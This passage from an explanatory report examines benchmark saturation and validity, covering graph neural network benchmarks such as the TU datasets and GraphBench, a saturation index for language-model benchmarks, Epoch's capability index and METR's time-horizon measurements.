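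The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem. Ritzert didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and the papers average about 31 results each. If a paper had 30 baseline results and all the differences were noise, tests at the 5% level would still flag at least one as too low about half the time, assuming the tests were independent. The figure for individual results is more convincing. A significantly better score already existed for 16.8% of them, whereas chance would produce about 2.5% if each result had one earlier score to compare with, and more if it had several.

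The extraction has limits too:

- In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, after Ritzert removed known incompatible rows, but the pipeline found only 63.9% of the results it should have.
- It covers only papers with source files on a public preprint server, which has about 80% of the papers from the three main machine-learning conferences.
- It sometimes combines results from different evaluation procedures, and it treats methods with the same name as the same method. Some "outdated" baselines may really be different versions of a network.

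Fewer papers now use the TU datasets, but many still use other old benchmarks. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five major dataset groups, 42.4% used a group of older node-classification datasets, such as Texas and Squirrel. This group has known flaws, including small datasets and test data that leaked into training.

### Do poor benchmarks threaten the field?

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks change. They think the field has focused on tasks of little practical value, especially molecular graphs that leave out the 3D positions of atoms. Many graphs are also constructed arbitrarily. For example, nobody has shown that turning photos into graphs of patches helps with recognising objects. Weak baselines and inconsistent procedures make progress hard to measure. They also blame these problems for the lack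 of large pre-trained graph models comparable to those for text.

Their clearest evidence comes from PCQM4Mv2, which has 3.7 million molecules. Papers on transformers usually compare their networks with a GINE score from 2021, an error of 0.1195. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retuned GINE with 20 layers and reached 0.0913, or 0.0898 with the random-walk encoding. The transformers they list range from 0.0832 to 0.0910. The best transformer's error was therefore 30% below the old baseline but only 7% below the best retuned score, so a weak baseline can evidently distort a comparison even when there are millions of training graphs. The retuned GINE also had about six times as many parameters as the old one (22.7 million), which is similar to some of the transformers.

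Another of their experiments is less convincing. They replaced the edges in three OGB molecule datasets with a fixed pattern unrelated to chemistry, and networks did at least as well as with the real edges in five of nine comparisons. But they ran each network only three times, with standard deviations of up to 12 points. On HIV, GIN reached a ROC-AUC of 69.7% with the real edges, compared with the 77.7% that Coupette and colleagues obtained. A poorly trained network may gain little from edges that would help a better-trained one.

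They recommend more work on problems that are naturally graphs, such as route planning, chip design and relational databases. Every benchmark should include tuned baselines that ignore graph structure, and competitions with hidden test sets could make results harder to game.

The stronger claim about relevance is open to doubt. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues themselves mention that GNNs have helped discover antibiotics and improve weather forecasts, so researchers have done useful work despite the benchmarks. They also discuss the success of related research on 3D structures, such as proteins, but argue that the graph is often secondary in that work.

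A benchmark's practical relevance also doesn't determine how well it separates architectures. BREC's graph pairs have no practical use, yet they separate architectures by expressiveness very well. Every reasonable network could score the same on a commercially important dataset.

### GraphBench

Ten of the position paper's twelve authors then worked on a replacement, *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025). It has 38 datasets covering social networks, electronic circuits, chip design, combinatorial optimisation, logic problems, graph algorithms and weather. The tasks include making predictions for nodes, edges and whole graphs, and generating new graphs.

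Each GraphBench dataset comes with a fixed split and its own performance measures, and the benchmark includes tuning scripts so that teams can search for settings in the same way. Some splits deliberately make the test data different from the training data. In the Bluesky social network task, models learn from earlier posts and predict how much engagement users will receive later. In the graph algorithm tasks, the test graphs are larger than the training graphs.

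The first results separate architectures, but the best one changes with the task. In the circuit datasets, networks predict the efficiency and output voltage of randomly generated power converters. Stoll and colleagues removed isomorphic copies, so these can't create a label ceiling or leak into the test set. The table shows relative squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

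| Target and number of components | GIN | GCN+ | GIN+ | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 5 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Efficiency, 7 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |
| Efficiency, 10 | 0.44 ± 0.13 | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Voltage, 5 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| Voltage, 7 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
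| Voltage, 10 | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.03 |

The enhanced message-passing networks are slightly better on the smallest circuits, and the transformer is clearly better on most of the larger ones. The larger circuits have less training data because simulating them takes a lot of computation. So the transformer led where data were scarcer, the opposite of what we'd expect if more flexible networks always needed more examples. But the larger circuits are also more complex, so these results don't isolate the effect of training-set size.

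On Bluesky, networks that used the graph generally beat structure-blind ones. Stoll and colleagues measured how well each network ranked users by future likes, replies and reposts in three versions of the dataset, and GIN+ beat GCN+ in all nine comparisons. Neither used a positional encoding. In the version where edges represent quotes, for example, GIN+ had a rank correlation of 0.36 for replies, compared with 0.30 for GCN+. GIN+ may have done better because GIN's sum preserves the number of interactions a user has, which also helped it on REDDIT-BINARY.

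The optimisation results are harder to interpret. One task is to predict the size of a graph's largest set of nodes with no edges between them. Stoll and colleagues say that solving such problems requires more expressive power than 1-WL has, which suggests that more expressive networks should do better. But 1-WL can distinguish almost all random graphs, so tests on random graphs may not reveal this limit.

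On one type of graph, GIN's average error was 0.292 and GIN+'s was 0.0006. The correct answer is always a whole number, so an error of 0.0006 would mean GIN+ solved almost every instance of a very hard problem exactly. It seems more likely that the two figures use different scales. GCN+ and GIN+ had similar errors on most of the six graph datasets, so this task doesn't clearly separate those two architectures either.

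## Do saturated benchmarks hide differences elsewhere in machine learning?

Leading models also tie on many language-model benchmarks. By one measure, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks had lost most of their ability to separate models, although that share depends heavily on how the measure accounts for the number of test questions.

### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues compute their index from the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of test items $n$:

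$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

$R$ is the gap among the leading models divided by its standard error. The index $S$ is 1 for an exact tie and approaches 0 as $R$ grows. When $R$ is 0.5, 1 and 2, $S$ is 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, respectively. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9, so a benchmark counts as highly saturated when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

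The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much a larger test counts. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary standard error for two models tested on separate samples. Akhtar and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, which replaces the number of items with its square root, so 500 questions count as about 22 and 10,000 count as 100. They chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. But larger tests do measure more precisely, and setting $\alpha = 0.5$ discards much of that precision.

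### What Akhtar and colleagues found

The team began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. The final 60 include school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), software repair (SWE-bench) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

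Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, and very high on 14. The team then checked which features went with it:

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 24 months and over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated; the trend alone was not significant |
| Test size | all 60 | larger tests were less saturated |
| Test data | 56 public, 4 private | no clear difference |
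| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | no clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | no significant difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but also older |
| Who wrote the items | experts, crowdworkers, programs | expert-written less saturated at similar ages |
| Known flaws, such as wrong answers | 40 with, 20 without | flawed ones more saturated, but also older |

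When the team put these features into one regression, age and test size had the most consistent effects. After controlling for age, the team found no significant link between citation counts and saturation.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The link with test size comes partly from the index's formula. If the best and fifth-best models are four points apart and both score near 80%, the index is about 0.95 with 100 questions and 0.61 with 10,000. Four private benchmarks are far too few to show that hiding the test data makes no difference.

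Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers repeatedly optimise for them, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Older benchmarks may simply be easier for today's models.

### How much depends on α

The paper analyzes five benchmarks in detail. The last column of the table shows their indices, recalculated for this report with $\alpha = 1$.

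| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all. Across all 60 benchmarks, the two values of $\alpha$ give similar rankings (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stay in the same one of the paper's five categories. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes are between neighbouring categories, but three of these five examples move by two or three categories. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

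The formula also doesn't account for the models having answered the same questions. A paired comparison could usually detect smaller gaps, so the index probably overstates how many benchmarks have stopped separating models.

### The index applied to the TU datasets

The indices in the next table are also new calculations, made by applying the formula to the accuracies in the GIN paper. Each index compares the best and fifth-best of the paper's seven methods, except on COLLAB and REDDIT-BINARY, where only five methods have results.

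| Dataset | Graphs | Best (%) | Fifth-best (%) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 52.3 | 51.1 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| PTC | 344 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 80.6 | 78.9 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 86.0 | 80.2 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
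| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, six of the eight datasets are highly saturated. The exceptions are NCI1 and REDDIT-BINARY, the two on which the order of the networks best matched the theory. With $\alpha = 1$, only PROTEINS is highly saturated.

MUTAG's index of 0.08 is misleading, because noise alone can spread out the scores on a small dataset. If seven equally accurate methods made independent errors, the best would lead the fifth-best by about 1.2 standard errors on average, which gives an index of about 0.2. The actual gap on MUTAG is 1.6 standard errors, and much of that could be noise. Choosing $\alpha = 0.5$ hides this problem, but it also makes COLLAB look saturated, although COLLAB has 27 times as many graphs as MUTAG. A paired test on each graph's predictions would be better than either version of the index, but published tables don't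 include those predictions.

The result also depends on which methods the table includes. On REDDIT-BINARY, GIN leads the next-best network by just 2.4 points, while the fifth-best method is an averaging network that can do no better than chance.

### Does a low plateau mean the task has a limit?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the same index to look for limits that no model can exceed. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as

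$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the target output and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, where the question determines the answer. It is lower for a story prompt, because the best story also depends on the reader's taste. IMDB-MULTI has a similar limit, since the same graph can belong to films of different genres.

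Majumdar added seven writing benchmarks to Akhtar and colleagues' data on code, mathematics and question answering. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, although most of the seven had top scores well below the maximum.

A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness shared by all current models. The index is also less suitable for writing, because its standard error assumes a score that averages right and wrong answers, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that ratings by judges need their own estimates of uncertainty. $R^*$ limits how well a model can predict one particular output, whereas a judge could give full marks to many different stories.

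### Three causes of a tie

The index can't show why models tie. Three causes need different remedies, and recent language-model benchmarks provide an example of each.

A benchmark can hide differences between models when their scores are close to the maximum. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Akhtar and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 99.2% (496 correct answers) and the fifth-best model at 98.2% (491). A future model with a perfect score would beat o3 by only four questions, too few for a paired test to show a significant difference. More questions of the same kind would make the comparison more precise, but a better model still couldn't beat o3 by a full percentage point. The benchmark would need harder questions to separate stronger models by a wide margin.

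A benchmark may fail to separate models because it has too few test items. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software. In a leaderboard snapshot from February 2026, 173 models had attempted its 500 tasks, and two shared the lead at 79.2%, which left plenty of room to improve. But if two models disagree on 10% of the tasks, a test of this size can reliably detect only gaps of four points or more. The paper also estimates that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' score, because models at the top of a long leaderboard are more likely to have been lucky. Choosing a network's best epoch inflates its score in the same way. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks in the study, the leading tier contained more than one model.

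Benchmark items may not measure what they are supposed to. Akhtar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues, who found that models can learn to choose the right option on some multiple-choice tests without reading the question. Two models could tie on such a test even if one understood the questions much better. Graph benchmarks have the same problem when a baseline that ignores graph structure matches a GNN. Adding more questions with the same shortcut would make the scores more precise, but they still wouldn't measure understanding.

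The third issue is what researchers call construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability its users draw conclusions about. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. They found problems in how benchmarks define the ability, choose tasks and score answers, all of which can undermine the conclusions people draw from the results.

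One benchmark can have more than one of these problems. OpenAI reported that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant software during training. Adding more tasks from the same source would reduce the noise but would not fix either problem.

### A heavily used benchmark can still rank models

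Reusing a benchmark doesn't inevitably saturate it. Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection process. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test images, the models that seemed best should have lost much of their advantage on the new ones.

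Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Models with higher accuracy on the old images also tended to lose less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that overfitting to the old test set was not the main cause of the drop.

The old ranking was reliable partly because ImageNet's test set is large. The usual test has 50,000 images, enough to detect a gap of 0.4 points between two models that disagree on 10% of them. On MUTAG, the gap would have to be 6.5 points. The models Recht and colleagues tested also differed in accuracy by more than 20 points, so the overall order could hold even if some models with similar accuracy swapped places. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the benchmark can separate the few best models, and Akhtar and colleagues note that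 most new models are now close to ImageNet's ceiling.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, suggests that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. We can use MATH-500 to identify a model that is much worse than all five of its leaders, even though we can't use it to determine which of the five is best at mathematics.

### Harder tests and their cost

When scores approach the maximum, the obvious response is to write harder questions. The five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data spanned 11.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Replacing old questions with new ones of similar difficulty separates models less effectively. LiveBench's creators update it regularly, but its top models were still only 1.1 points apart, at around 79%.

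Hard tests become more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend measures that take less work. Leaderboards could publish confidence intervals and the spread of scores among the leading models, and benchmark creators could decide in advance when to revise or retire their benchmarks.

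### Merging many benchmarks

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Scales of this kind typically give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, then fit

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A scale that combines easy and hard benchmarks can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, because easy benchmarks separate weak models and hard ones separate strong models. Combining evidence from several tests can also help when no single test is large enough to distinguish the models.

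Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. Epoch had just adopted a Bayesian method that estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gave Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities are more informative than a ranking, which would put Astra first in both cases.

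Saturated benchmarks can still cause trouble on a merged scale. In the formula above, a model needs infinite capability to score 100%, so the analyst has to replace perfect scores with a lower value. If the slope is 1, replacing 100% with 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 2.3 units. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) found that this choice affects the new version of the ECI.

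A scale that combines benchmarks also can't measure what those benchmarks leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index.

### Scoring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model has a horizon of $h$ hours, a simple curve for its chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

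$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of eight hours, a model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks.

Any set of tasks can measure horizons only up to some limit, although the scale itself has none. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Nine months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's original plot, horizons doubled about every four months.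 At that rate, an eight-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours in a year. Timing two people on each of 50 64-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

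The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate what a model can do on less clearly defined work.

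### What carries over to graph benchmarks

The same statistics apply to small test sets in graph and language benchmarks, and both need checks for shortcuts, but their histories differ. The best score in the paper that introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021 was 6.9%, and the leading models tied at near-perfect scores only after years of progress. On PROTEINS, GIN and its weaker variants were within 0.7 points of each other in the first comparison, at about 76%, so years of optimisation for the benchmark can't explain that tie.

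Graph benchmarks also differ from language benchmarks because a GNN usually trains on the benchmark's own graphs, while a language model learns mostly from other data. A small language benchmark therefore usually just makes comparisons less precise, but a small graph dataset can also limit what the models learn.

Of the three responses, harder items carry over best to graph classification, provided that the difficulty doesn't come from noisy labels. A merged scale makes most sense when models rank similarly across tasks. On GraphBench, enhanced message-passing networks led on small circuits and a transformer led on most of the larger ones, so a single score would hide the most useful result. Human working time has no obvious equivalent for predicting whether a compound is mutagenic, because chemists determine that by experiment.

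Construct validity is easier to establish for expressiveness than for most abilities of language models. A network that reliably separates graphs on which 1-WL provably fails must be more expressive than GIN. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it may have reasoned its way to the answer or remembered a similar problem, and we have no comparable theorem to determine which.
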